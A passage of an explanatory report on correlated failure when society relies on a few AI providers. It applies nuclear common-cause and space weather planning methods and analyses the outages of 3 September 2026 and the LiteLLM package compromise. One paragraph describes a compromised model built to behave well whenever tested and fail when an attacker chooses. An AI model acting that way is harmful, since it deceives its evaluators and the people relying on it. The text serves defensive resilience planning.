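# Correlated Failure When Society Depends on a Few AI Models: Planning, Backup and Diversity

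## What correlated failure is and why reliance on a few AI models creates it

Failures are correlated when they happen together more often than they would if they were independent. Engineers have studied correlated failure in reactors and aircraft for decades. It now concerns anyone who runs an essential service on AI, because hospitals, banks, software firms and government offices get much of their AI from the same few companies. When one company's model stops working or starts giving bad answers, all its customers have the same problem at once.

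### Why duplicates fail together

Suppose two backup generators each fail to start once in a hundred tries. If the failures are independent, the probability that both generators fail on the same try is 0.01 × 0.01, or once in 10,000. In general, the chance that both fail is the chance that the first fails times the chance that the second fails given that the first has. This second number may be far above 1%. If it is 20%, because both generators draw on one tank of fuel that sometimes goes stale, the pair fails once in 500 tries. That is twenty times as often as if the failures were independent, although neither generator is any less reliable on its own.

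The NRC, the United States' nuclear regulator, has concluded from operating experience and risk studies at commercial plants that failures with a shared cause contribute significantly to the time that safety systems are out of action, because they can defeat the duplication designed to protect against failure. Bäckström, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications* that a shared cause breaks the assumption that components fail independently, so the probability of one failure depends on what has happened to the other components.

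A slightly larger example shows where the extra failures come from. Stott, Britton and colleagues, in *Common Cause Failure Modeling*, a comparison of aerospace and nuclear practice, work through a system of three identical components that needs any two of them to run. Its probability of failure is roughly

3Q₁² + 3Q₂ + Q₃

where Q₁ is the chance that a given component fails for reasons of its own, Q₂ the chance that a shared cause takes out a given pair and no more, and Q₃ the chance that a shared cause takes out all three. Only Q₁ appears squared, because separate failures have to coincide to do any harm, whereas a shared cause has to occur only once. Put Q₁ at 1% and the first term comes to 0.03%. A shared cause that disables all three components a tenth as often, 0.1% of the time, adds more than three times that amount. And if the manufacturer halves Q₁ by building better components,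 the first term falls to a quarter while the other two stay where they were. Past a certain point, then, better components buy very little.

### The engineers' vocabulary

Redundancy means having more than one component able to do the same job. A householder whose cellar floods has redundancy if they install two electric pumps, either of which can keep the cellar dry. If a storm cuts the power and both pumps stop, that is a common-cause failure, in which several components fail through one shared cause. The mains supply that feeds both pumps is the coupling factor, the shared property through which one cause can affect them all. Replacing one electric pump with a petrol one adds diversity, which is redundancy using components that differ in ways meant to stop one cause from disabling them all.

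It is useful to distinguish the cause from the coupling factor because people can often find the coupling factor before a failure, even when they can't predict the cause. Nobody knows when the next storm will come or which power pole it will bring down, but anyone can check beforehand and see that both pumps in the cellar share a socket.

Older texts often use the term "common-mode failure", which Stott and colleagues trace to a 1975 American reactor safety study. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2022), which advises the NRC, prefers "common-cause" as the broader term. A critic at the Rand Corporation called the 1975 study's numbers for common-mode failures "extremely weak". The beta factor, a simple measure of how much of a component's unreliability is shared with its duplicates, also dates from 1975.

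The committee was writing about software, where duplication protects less than it does with pumps. Two pumps from the same factory wear out at different times, but two copies of a program contain the same mistakes from the day they are installed, and the same input can trigger them in both. For this reason, if a common-cause failure could disable a safety function, American policy since 1993 has required the applicant to provide a different means of doing the job and to document why the same failure is unlikely to disable both. The committee also wants operators to have a manual way of shutting the reactor down that does not depend on software.

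A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that serves as the base for many different applications, much as a carmaker may put one engine in a van, a taxi and an ambulance. A flaw in the engine's design then affects all three vehicles. A provider is a company that runs a foundation model and sells access to it but keeps control of the model itself. A hospital's note-taking tool and a bank's fraud checker can therefore look unrelated and still depend on the same model, running in the same data centres.

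### How concentrated AI use is

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published their fourth joint survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 86% of them use AI, compared with 75% in 2024, though the regulators warn that changes in who responded limit the comparison. Outside suppliers account for 39% of the AI systems that firms reported. Among systems that firms rate as highly material, meaning roughly those that matter most to the business, the share is 53%, up from 35% two years earlier. Firms therefore depend on outside suppliers more for their important systems than for the rest, and this dependence has also grown faster for the important systems.

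Firms that buy computing from outside mostly buy from the same few sellers. In the survey, the three largest suppliers hold 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. In the Bank of England's older *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three made up 44% of reported model providers and 73% of cloud providers. The 44% is probably out of date, because foundation models made up only 17% of AI uses in that survey, whereas generative AI now makes up 56% of reported systems. Cloud provision was also more concentrated than model provision, which matters because two banks that use different models may well rent their computers from the same company.

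*Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents rate critical dependencies on third parties as a high or severe concern today, and 63% expect to do so within one to three years. Nikhil Rathi, who runs the FCA, warned that one breakdown at a supplier with thousands of client firms could "reverberate across the financial system". The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) raises a similar concern about the spread of common technologies and providers. Designation as a critical third party puts a company's resilience under direct oversight. So far the Treasury has designated the British or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

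Outside finance, the figures come mostly from companies. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, or about one person in seven worldwide if each user is a different person. This figure measures reach, but it doesn't show how many of those people would be in trouble if the service stopped for a day.

Payment records come closer to measuring what businesses depend on. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses data from Ramp, which handles business spending in the United States. In October 2026, 56.8% of Ramp's business customers paid for AI; 44.8% paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI. The Anthropic and OpenAI shares add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of customers, about half of those that pay for AI, must be paying both. This is only slightly reassuring, because a firm whose programmers use one model and whose support desk uses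 the other has no backup for either.

Investors' estimates show even heavier concentration, but they deserve more suspicion. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts Anthropic at 55% of enterprise spending on language model APIs, OpenAI at 31% and Google at 9%, leaving 5% for everyone else. Menlo has invested in Anthropic. Its report draws on a survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers, according to the Chinese business reporter 岳 (2026) in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*.

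Spending is also an imperfect guide to dependence. In Menlo's figures, open models, which users can download and run themselves, account for 4% of spending but 19% of use, because they are much cheaper. The market is therefore less concentrated by use than by revenue. But one supplier also dominates the market for open models. 岳 reports that 61% of American enterprises' spending on open models goes to Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot, and that 89% goes to Chinese models overall.

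These sources support the claim that a large part of AI use now depends on a handful of companies, including much of the most important use in at least one critical sector. None of them includes a count of how many essential services would stop or go wrong if one particular model did, which is what a planner would most like to know.

### Four ways a model can fail its users

The simplest failure is unavailability, when the model does not respond or responds too slowly to be useful, as in the AI outages of 3 September 2026. Users notice almost at once, the provider has strong reasons to fix the problem quickly, and work can resume once service is restored.

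A model that is silently wrong is a harder case. For example, a provider might update a model, and hospital software built on it might start omitting one class of drug allergy from patient summaries. The summaries would still arrive on time and read well, and no alarm would go off, so nobody would switch to a standby. Errors would build up in the records until someone happened to check, and they would remain there after the model was repaired. Reactor engineers know a cruder version of this problem, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards lists silent failures among the new hazards that software brings to safety systems. Buyers of AI are often badly placed to catch such errors. Wraight reports that only 24% of respondents to the British survey claim deep knowledge of the AI systems they buy, compared with 77% for the ones they build, and that 81% rely on assurances and contracts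 from the vendor.

Compromise means deliberate corruption of a model, its training data or the software that delivers it. From the outside it may look exactly like silent error, but an attacker chooses when the model fails and whom it harms, and may have arranged for it to behave well whenever anyone tests it. A long record of good performance is therefore decent evidence against an accidental defect but much weaker evidence against compromise, since the attacker may be waiting to act.

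Finally, users may lose a model that still works because its provider retires an old version, changes its terms or leaves a country, or because a government bans its sale or use. They may get months of warning or none, and no repair will bring the model back. Open models offer some protection, because users who hold a copy can keep running it after the developer stops supporting it. They offer much less protection against the user's own government. If nine-tenths of American spending on open models goes to Chinese ones, a single US government order could make most of that supposedly independent backup illegal to use.

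These differences determine which preparations work. A second copy of the same model in another data centre protects against some outages, but not against a defect, which the copy shares, or a ban, which applies to both copies.

### One model failing, or several

Correlated failure can mean that one model fails for all its users or that several models fail together. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, call these single-model and multi-model systemic risk. (They add two more levels, for models built into large online platforms and into institutions such as courts and police forces.) Their example of single-model risk is a systematic bias in a leading language model that appears in hiring, lending and content moderation because all three use that model. Their example of multi-model risk is a set of institutions that all sell at the same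 moment when markets are under stress, because their models come from similar data or designs. Both are forms of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models with shared parts.

Each of the four kinds of failure can happen at either level:

| Failure | One model fails for all its users | Several models fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable | A provider's own login system breaks | A cloud company that hosts several providers goes down |
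| Silently wrong | A faulty update reaches every customer | Models with similar training data repeat the same mistake |
| Compromised | An attacker corrupts one model's training data | An attacker corrupts a software component that several providers use |
| Withdrawn | The owner retires the model | A government bars a whole class of models |

A contract with a second provider helps with the events in the middle column, as long as the customer can move its work across, but it may not help at all with those in the right-hand column. Customers usually cannot tell from the contract which column an event would fall into, because they cannot see the parts that the providers share.

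One model's failure can also cause others to fail. When one provider goes down, its customers may rush to another and overload it. Bank runs spread in a similar way, and most writing on financial crises focuses on this mechanism. Hacker and colleagues quote a standard definition of systemic risk from finance that refers to "breakdowns in an entire system", and another that describes losses passing along a chain of institutions. A defect in a shared model, by contrast, can affect two hospitals within the same hour even if they have no contact with each other.

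Hacker and colleagues classify risks but give no data on how often they occur. Their criticism of the EU's AI Act is still useful for planning. The Act presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" behind systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. They object that this test can miss a smaller model deep inside critical infrastructure and catch a huge one that hardly anybody relies on. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, uses reach instead, and applies its heaviest duties to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Reach is surely a better measure for correlated failure, since the damage depends on who is using the model and for what. But a count of users would still rank a model that a million people use for recipes above one that a dozen hospitals use to check prescriptions.

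### The comparison with space weather

Officials who plan for severe space weather have long faced a similar problem. A large solar eruption can disturb power grids, satellites, navigation signals and aircraft radio over much of the globe within the same day or two. Most emergency planning assumes that trouble is local. A region that loses its power lines in a storm borrows crews and spare equipment from the region next door, and a hospital that has to close sends its patients to another. A solar storm may leave few unaffected neighbours to ask. The failure of a widely used AI model creates the same problem, except that location has little to do with who is affected. A hospital may find that every other hospital in its county is unaffected because they use a different model, or that the other hospitals, the ambulance service and the software firm it would call for help have all lost the same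 one.

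## Tracing what AI services have in common

A hospital can find out in advance which of its departments would lose AI at the same time, and whether neighbouring hospitals would lose it too. Contracts alone aren't enough, because they show which companies the hospital pays but seldom what those companies depend on. Planners therefore start with the work that must not stop and trace what each task depends on, down to the buildings, cables and laws.

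### The procedure

1. List the critical functions. Describe each one as a job with a time limit, such as "a pharmacist can check a new prescription within ten minutes", because the limit determines how long an outage has to last before it does harm.
2. Trace each function down through eight layers: the application that staff use, the gateway software that passes requests to models, the model, the provider, the data centre, the network, the power supply and the legal jurisdiction. Record the particular version, site or company at each layer. "An American cloud" is too vague to compare with anything.
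3. Trace every backup in the same way, and note whether the function needs both of two items or can run on either.
4. Mark every item that appears under more than one function, or under both a main system and its backup.

Here is the result for an imaginary hospital with three functions and no backups:

| Layer | Discharge letters | Telephone advice | Prescription checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Bought letter-writing tool | Bought call-handling tool | Hospital's own program |
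| Gateway | Gateway G | None | Gateway G |
| Model | Model A | Model B | Model B |
| Provider | Company A | Company B | Company B |
| Data centre | Site 1 | Site 1 | Site 2 |
| Network | Carrier 1 | Carrier 1 | Carrier 2 |
| Power | Grid 1 | Grid 1 | Grid 2 |
| Jurisdiction | United States | United States | United States |

Letters and telephone advice run in the same building, though a purchasing manager who looked only at the provider row would think they were separate. Prescription checks run in a different building but share a gateway with the letters and a model with the advice line. An American export ban could stop all three services.

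If a function has a backup, any item that both the main system and the backup need is a single point of failure, because losing it stops the function whatever else still works. If the switch that staff use only in emergencies to move to the backup breaks on an ordinary day, the function carries on but no longer has a backup, and probably nobody notices.

The planner will eventually have a question that no supplier will answer. The planner should then write "unknown" and treat two unknowns in the same row as possibly the same item until someone shows that they differ.

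This will produce many marks, and some matter more than others. Nuclear analysts have the same problem, and the NRC warns that modelling uncertainty can lead them to overestimate the potential for common-cause failure. It names the grouping of components as one area where its guidance needs work. For each mark, it helps to ask which of the four kinds of failure (unavailability, silent error, compromise or withdrawal) could spread through that item. For example, a shared power grid can make two models unavailable at once, but it can't cause the silent error of both leaving out the same allergy.

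### Coupling factors and their AI counterparts

The eight layers cover what a service runs on. They are less good at catching similarities in how people build and look after it. For these, planners can borrow from NUREG/CR-5485, an American manual of 1998 on modelling common-cause failure in reactors, which gives design, hardware, function, installation, maintenance and environment as examples of coupling factors. The manual long predates foundation models, so the right-hand column below is an analogy:

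| Coupling factor | What two pumps might share | What two AI services might share |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The same drawings | Training data, a base model or a safety filter |
| Hardware | Parts from one maker | A type of chip or a data centre |
| Function | The same duty, started by the same signal | The same task, so that one unusual document reaches both |
| Installation | The crew that fitted them | A gateway, a code library or instructions that one contractor wrote |
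| Maintenance | A repair crew and its schedule | Automatic updates, configuration changes or stored passwords |
| Environment | A room that can flood | Power, network, law or a surge in demand |

A shared function is the least obvious of these links. Suppose a hospital uses one model to write summaries and a different model to check them. If the dose in a scanned letter is badly smudged, both models may misread it because they work from the same scan, even though they share no software.

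Nuclear analysts use such similarities to decide which components to model together as a common-cause component group. The NRC, following the manual, describes these components as usually similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, with a high potential to fail from the same cause. A backup from a different maker is less likely to share a design flaw, but it may still belong in the group if the same crew services it in the same room.

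### The outages of 3 September 2026

On 3 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude, SpaceXAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT all failed within an hour and a half. The times below come from the companies' status pages, as relayed by several reports. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* gives the starting times for Claude and Grok, and eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* gives the length of Grok's outage. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the end of Claude's outage and the start of OpenAI's routing error. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status updates, shows when OpenAI closed its incident.

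| Service | Began (UTC) | Ended (UTC) | Duration | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | 2 h 53 min | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:07 | 3 h 37 min | An outage at its Memphis compute centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 16:55 | 2 h 12 min | A routing error |

Xinhua reports that OpenAI put a fix in place for the routing error at 15:17, after 34 minutes, and that its status page later showed another period of errors. All three services were therefore disrupted at the same time for about half an hour, and perhaps for an hour and a half. OpenAI posted its first notice at 14:58, a quarter of an hour after the error began, so a customer who relied on the status page to trigger a switch to a backup would have lost that time.

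Anthropic's outage lasted longer for some models than for others. According to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), Anthropic announced at 13:41 that it had found the cause, and at 13:50 it listed seven affected models. By 15:25 only two of them, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, were still failing. A customer who could switch to another Claude model might have recovered almost an hour earlier without changing provider.

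There were complaints about Google's Gemini as well, but 9to5Google notes that Google never reported an official outage.

SpaceXAI's explanation attracted the most attention. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* quotes the company, which also apologised to "our impacted compute partners" for the failure in Memphis. SpaceXAI did not name the partners, but Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) puts the rent at $1.25 billion a month.

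### One failure or several?

Nobody has confirmed a common cause for all three outages. Anthropic has not publicly tied its "infrastructure issue" to Memphis, and OpenAI did not mention an outside company in its explanation. The services may have shared some infrastructure, users switching away from one service may have overloaded the next, or the timing may have been a coincidence. The explanation may differ by company.

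Shared infrastructure is a good explanation for the Claude and Grok outages. They began seven minutes apart, the two companies have a known physical link, and SpaceXAI's apology shows that at least one other company lost computing capacity that morning. The start times depend on when each company's monitoring detected the errors, so the fact that Claude's outage began first is only weak evidence against this explanation.

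A harder problem is that if Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, Grok presumably runs somewhere else. Constantin reports that SpaceX rented out the site after having trouble connecting it to two other campuses more than ten miles away. For a single failure to hit both services, either the sites would have to share whatever failed, such as a network link, power supply or control system, or Grok would still have to depend on some equipment at Colossus 1. SpaceXAI's phrase "our Memphis compute center" is too vague to settle this. Anthropic also uses infrastructure from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so losing Memphis would not have stopped everything it runs. That fits the uneven recovery of its models, but so would many other faults.

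The case that shared infrastructure caused OpenAI's outage is weak. The outage started 73 minutes after Grok's. ITPro found no reported downtime that day at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, denied any significant disruption. CircleID points out that a dependency missing from public status pages could still have been involved, but that is possible for any two outages.

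Some users on X suggested that people who had lost Claude and Grok switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The order of the outages fits this explanation and the delay is plausible, but it cannot explain the first two outages, which began almost together. OpenAI blamed a routing error, not heavy demand, though the two can be connected. OpenAI (2026) traced a 40-minute ChatGPT failure on 14 July to a routing change that sent too much traffic to too little of its capacity, and a fault of that kind would do more damage on a busy morning. But the July failure happened without a rival's outage, which suggests that the September one could have too.

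Info-Tech Research Group cites a sharp rise in complaints about Gemini, and in failures of outside software that calls it, between about 14:45 and 15:15 UTC. This closely matches OpenAI's routing error, which lasted from 14:43 to 15:17. ChatGPT's users may have been moving to Gemini and straining it, or they may simply have been reporting every chatbot. OpenAI could largely settle the question about its own service by publishing its traffic for the hour before 14:43 and a record of any configuration changes at that moment.

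How likely is plain coincidence? Outages are now frequent. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) reports the number of days on which user complaints about a service exceeded ten times their usual level. Across four major AI apps there were six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives ChatGPT's uptime over 90 days as 99.64%, which means about eight hours of downtime. If a typical outage lasts an hour, that is eight outages in 2,160 hours. Claude or Grok was down for 3 hours 44 minutes on 3 September, so the chance that a ChatGPT outage would begin in that window by luck is about

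8 × 3.73 / 2,160 ≈ 1.4%

The chance of a coincidental overlap is much higher during a bad spell. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) reports that OpenAI had four incidents in four days in July. At one incident a day, the chance rises to about 16%. People also ask whether an overlap is a coincidence only on days when outages overlap, which makes any particular overlap look more surprising than it is. For both reasons, a coincidence is quite believable for OpenAI.

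Coincidence is much less believable for Claude and Grok. Even if Claude failed once every day, the chance of it starting to fail within seven minutes of a given Grok outage would be about 1% (14 minutes out of 1,440). Notebookcheck puts Claude's uptime at 99.4%, so the true chance is probably several times lower.

Most likely, something in Memphis took down Grok and at least part of Claude, and OpenAI had a separate fault that extra demand may have made worse. Planners can act on this before it is proven. An organisation that uses Grok as the backup for Claude should assume that the two share a site until Anthropic shows that they don't. One that uses ChatGPT as the backup has more reason to think the infrastructure is separate, but it still needs to ask whether there will be spare capacity when everyone else switches too.

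### Failures in other layers

On 18 November 2025 the shared item was Cloudflare, a network company that stands between websites and their visitors, speeding up traffic and filtering out attacks. In Cloudflare's account, published the same day, its chief executive, Matthew Prince, explained that a change to database permissions had caused a query to return duplicate entries. The query built a file that Cloudflare uses to recognise automated visitors. The file doubled in size and exceeded a limit in the software that reads it, and the software crashed. Because Cloudflare sends a fresh copy of this file to its whole network every few minutes, having machines in hundreds of cities gave no protection. In the table above, this is coupling through maintenance.

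OpenAI (2025) describes the outage's effects on its own services. Between about 11:30 and 14:40 UTC that day, many people could not open ChatGPT on the web or OpenAI's other sites because of a faulty configuration at "an upstream third-party networking provider". OpenAI doesn't name the provider, but the date, times and cause all match Cloudflare's account. ChatGPT's mobile apps kept working, and so did the API, which other companies' software uses to call the models. So if two clinics used the same model from OpenAI, one could have lost access because its staff opened ChatGPT in a browser, while the other kept working because its staff used the mobile app. Someone who recorded only each clinic's model and its provider would have missed this difference.

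Prince's account also suggests caution in interpreting 3 September. Cloudflare's status page, which runs entirely outside Cloudflare's network, went down during the outage too. Some engineers took this as a sign that an attacker was targeting both the network and the status page, but it turned out to be a coincidence.

The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026 came through the gateway layer. LiteLLM is a free program that lets software call models from many providers in one standard way. Organisations often install it so that they can switch between providers. On 24 March attackers uploaded two poisoned versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers download code. These versions searched the computers they ran on for passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers. LiteLLM's maintainers traced the break-in to Trivy, a security scanner they used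 when building releases.

A gateway typically holds the access keys for every provider that its owner uses. An organisation with one key for Anthropic and another for OpenAI could therefore lose both in a single theft, and would have to cancel both at once, whether or not anything was wrong with either model. Some victims had never chosen LiteLLM at all, because other packages that they used installed it for them. The maintainers also reported that customers running LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made copy with fixed versions of its components, were not affected. Two organisations could both have written "LiteLLM" in the gateway row and faced quite different risks, which is why the trace should record the version and how it was installed. (What to do after finding compromised software is a separate problem, which belongs to containment.)

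### Two suppliers and one point of failure

Suppose a bank buys from two providers, each unavailable 0.5% of the time, and their outages are independent. Both are down at once 0.0025% of the time, or about 13 minutes a year. If the bank reaches both through one gateway that is unavailable 0.1% of the time, the gateway adds nearly nine hours of downtime a year. The second provider still helps, but the gateway now causes almost all the remaining downtime, so adding a third provider would barely reduce it.

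Besides a gateway, AI services may share a login system that every employee uses, the one engineer who knows how to change the settings, or a data centre that two providers rent. Cursor, a programming tool with two suppliers, Grok and Claude, also went down on 3 September. 9to5Google reports that Cursor blamed outages at both suppliers, which happened on the same morning.

Products from one provider are even less independent than they look. OpenAI (2026) describes a single incident on 2 June 2026 that slowed its API, caused its coding tool Codex to reject valid requests and stopped some people from logging in to ChatGPT. A company whose programmers used Codex and whose support desk used software built with the API might have listed these as two services, with separate contracts and budgets.

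### What customers cannot see

Customers can find some of these shared dependencies themselves. A technician can look up which network company handles a website's traffic, list the code packages in an application, and compare when the organisation's own requests to two providers failed. Many suppliers also publish a list of the subcontractors that handle customers' data. None of this shows which data centre processed a request, and the provider may change that from one hour to the next.

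Even after an outage, customers may not learn which supplier caused it. OpenAI (2026) reports that on 23 July 2026 a network maintenance failure at an infrastructure provider disrupted ChatGPT, the API and Codex. Service had begun to recover when the same provider's automatic defences against traffic floods caused a second wave of disruption. The incident lasted nearly seven hours. BTW Media counted 18 affected components, but noted that this count cannot be converted into a number of customers or an error rate. OpenAI's account describes the failure in some detail but does not name the provider, so customers cannot use it to check whether their backups relied on the same company.

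Only suppliers can answer the following questions, and a buyer has the most leverage to ask them before signing:

- Which data centres can serve our requests, who owns them, and which other AI companies rent space there?
- If the largest of these sites fails, what share of our requests can the others handle?
- Which outside companies could stop the service on their own, including those that handle networking and logins?
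- Is the model built on another developer's model, or trained on its outputs?
- Will you tell us when any of these answers changes, and name the company responsible after an outage?

Providers have some fair reasons for not publishing this information, since a list of critical sites would help attackers and rental agreements may be confidential. They could still share it in confidence with large customers, or with a regulator who can compare answers across the whole market. Regulators in some sectors can already require some of this disclosure. The comparison matters because no single provider has all the information either. Anthropic knows where Claude runs, but may not know which of its customers have chosen Grok as their backup.

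The answers also go out of date. A planner who traced Claude and Grok in April 2026 would have had no reason to connect them through Colossus 1. Anthropic signed the rental agreement in May, and in September the two services failed seven minutes apart.

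## Choosing the failures to plan for: methods from space weather

A hospital that knows which of its services share a data centre still has to decide whether to prepare for losing the centre for an hour or a week. That decision determines what backup it needs and how much to spend. Officials who plan for space weather face a similar choice about storms far worse than any they have seen. Britain's planners are useful to study because they publish their reasoning, including its weaknesses.

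### How planners choose a worst case

Hapgood, Horne and Angling (2026), in *Summary of space weather worst-case environments*, fill in the same form for each of 19 risks, from faulty railway signals to radiation in aircraft. They work with the UK's expert group on space weather. On each form the experts record:

- the physical quantity that threatens the system
- the worst value they can reasonably expect
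- how long it would last and how wide an area it would cover
- the likely effects
- how good the evidence is, and what research would improve it.

They concentrate on events that happen about once in 100 years, and consider rarer ones where there is good evidence of severe effects.

One of the two quantities the experts use for the power grid is how fast the Earth's magnetic field changes, because a changing field drives unwanted current through long power lines and into transformers, which can overheat. Their worst case is 5,000 nanotesla per minute. Britain's normal field is about 50,000 nanotesla, so it would change by about a tenth in one minute. In the past, changes above 500 nanotesla per minute have put the British grid at extra risk.

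The other quantity is the electric field that these changes create in the ground, which would peak locally above 20 volts per kilometre. A field of 20 volts per kilometre along a 100-kilometre line would add 2,000 volts. The worst spike would last between one and five minutes and could cover much of the UK, with smaller spikes over the following hours or days.

Space weather experts need data on both the magnetic field and the electric field because the magnetic records go back much further, while the electric field is more directly related to the damage but depends on the local rock. AI planners face the same trade-off between hours of downtime, which are easy to count, and the number of prescriptions that nobody checked, which is a better measure of harm.

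The notes on evidence are the part most worth copying, because anyone who uses the magnetic figure can see where it came from and decide how far to trust it. One study behind the figure relies on a single measurement of currents in a Swedish railway circuit in May 1921, which its author interpreted by scaling up from a smaller storm in 1982. Another applies the statistics of extreme events to readings from 1982 to 2010, a short record for estimating a once-in-a-century event. Later analyses for Canada, northern Europe and the UK gave similar results.

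### From one number to a national scenario

The UK government combines such estimates into a reasonable worst case, which it uses to judge its plans. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes this as the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. The Cabinet Office's *Severe space weather* entry in the 2025 register describes one to two weeks of solar activity on about the scale of the 1859 Carrington event, the largest solar storm on record.

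The National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026) gives the government's estimate of the likelihood of a severe storm as 5–25% within five years, or about one every 17 to 100 years. The range is one of the register's five standard bands, so it doesn't mean that the experts consider 25% as believable as 5%. No storm as large as the Carrington event of 1859 has hit the Earth since, which suggests a figure near the bottom of the band.

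The scenario then goes sector by sector:

| Sector | Worst-case effect in the UK | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Local power cuts | Up to a day if safety systems trip; months if transformers are damaged |
| Aviation | Widespread disruption | Several weeks |
| Satellite navigation | Loss or unreliable signals | Several days |
| Rail | No trains where the power is out; other effects unclear | At least as long as the power cut |

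Recovery can take far longer than the event. A five-minute spike can burn out a transformer, and Hapgood and colleagues estimate that replacing it would take one to two months even if there is a spare elsewhere in the country. Planners therefore record the length of the event and the recovery time separately.

Warning time depends on the type of space weather. A solar flare gives no warning, because forecasters see it only when its radiation arrives. Energetic particles give minutes to hours of warning. A coronal mass ejection is a huge cloud of material thrown off by the Sun. Forecasters can give grid operators an estimated arrival time 18 to 96 hours ahead, but they can't reliably estimate the cloud's strength until about 30 minutes before it hits.

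### What the auditors found

The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, praised the forecasting. The Met Office's space weather centre works around the clock on a budget of about £6.7 million a year, and foreign forecasters train with it. But it relies heavily on American satellites, several of which are past their planned lifespans.

The auditors were more critical of what the government knows about the effects. Officials understand fairly well how a power cut would affect other services, but they know much less about how short disruptions to satellite navigation would affect transport, or how widely radiation would cause errors in computer chips. The 2022 estimate of the economic damage, about £9 billion, is uncertain because current estimates assume that satellite navigation disappears completely, whereas in a real storm the signals would come and go, and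 would be unreliable while present. An AI planner who prepares only for complete outages makes the same mistake, because a model could also fail intermittently or give unreliable answers while it is running.

Chip errors also show what happens to a risk that nobody owns. In November 2025 airlines grounded about 6,000 aircraft for repairs after a computer malfunction made one of them lose altitude, which the manufacturer attributed to solar radiation. Yet British officials had been looking since August 2023 for a policy team to take responsibility for this kind of damage, and none had agreed. When officials asked for response plans covering 14 sectors, they received six replies, and only the one for aviation described any planning specific to space weather. (The electricity industry had its own plans.)

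The auditors also found that the government had never set a target for how resilient the country should be. Its 2021 strategy contains 12 commitments but no estimate of costs. Without a target, officials can't easily tell which measures they need or when they have done enough. A hospital that aims to be "resilient to AI outages" has the same problem. It could test itself against a specific target, such as "check the most urgent half of prescriptions within ten minutes each, for three days, without AI".

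Forecasts may not lead to action in time, either. The auditors expect the government to activate its national crisis committee only after the effects have begun, or too late for precautions such as closing airspace. Companies may also hesitate, because precautions cost money and the storm may turn out to be mild. The storm of May 2024 reached the top category on the international scale but did little harm.

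Progress since March has been clearest in forecasting, which was already the strongest part. UKRI's *UK strengthens defenses against severe solar storms* reports that five British forecasting models are moving into daily use and are due to be fully integrated by the end of 2026. The government published a new risk register in July and its *UK Space Strategy* (2026) in September. IBTimes UK's *Britain's £7.8bn Space Plan Will Track Satellite Attacks, Solar Storms and Debris* (2026) presents the strategy as partly a plan for monitoring solar storms.

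Responsibility for the risk seems less settled. The auditors addressed their recommendations to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had formally taken over coordination only in December 2025. The September strategy comes from the Ministry of Defence and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, so the work may have moved again. The auditors had also asked for a programme of exercises by September. As of March, Britain had not tested its plans in a full simulation with local responders, though other countries had held larger exercises, including the 2024 American exercise described in Johns Hopkins APL's *Space Weather TTX Report Summary* (2025).

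### Four scenarios for AI

British officials have so far treated AI mainly as a chronic risk, their term for slow problems that do damage over many years. A minister, Dan Jarvis, described it this way in February 2026, in an answer that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That category doesn't suit a sudden outage.

The 2026 register comes closer with a new risk, "digital resilience failure", which draws on the global IT outage of July 2024. The guide to the register puts it in the same box of the risk matrix as severe space weather, so officials rate the two as about equally likely and harmful. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* lists the shutdown of communications, emergency services, transport and financial systems among the effects of a digital outage. This risk could cover a large AI outage, but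 it would not cover a model that kept running and gave wrong answers.

The table below applies the space weather planners' form to AI, with one scenario for each of the four kinds of failure. E marks a value supported by at least one real event, and A marks an assumption.

| | Several providers down | Silent defect | Compromise | Forced withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Three large providers (E) | Everyone who uses one version of a model (A) | Everyone who installed one poisoned component, whichever models they use (E) | One provider, for all users in a country or sector (E) |
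| Duration | Three days (A) | One month before a fix (E) | Three months hidden, then harm at a time the attacker picks (A) | Four weeks (E) or permanent (A) |
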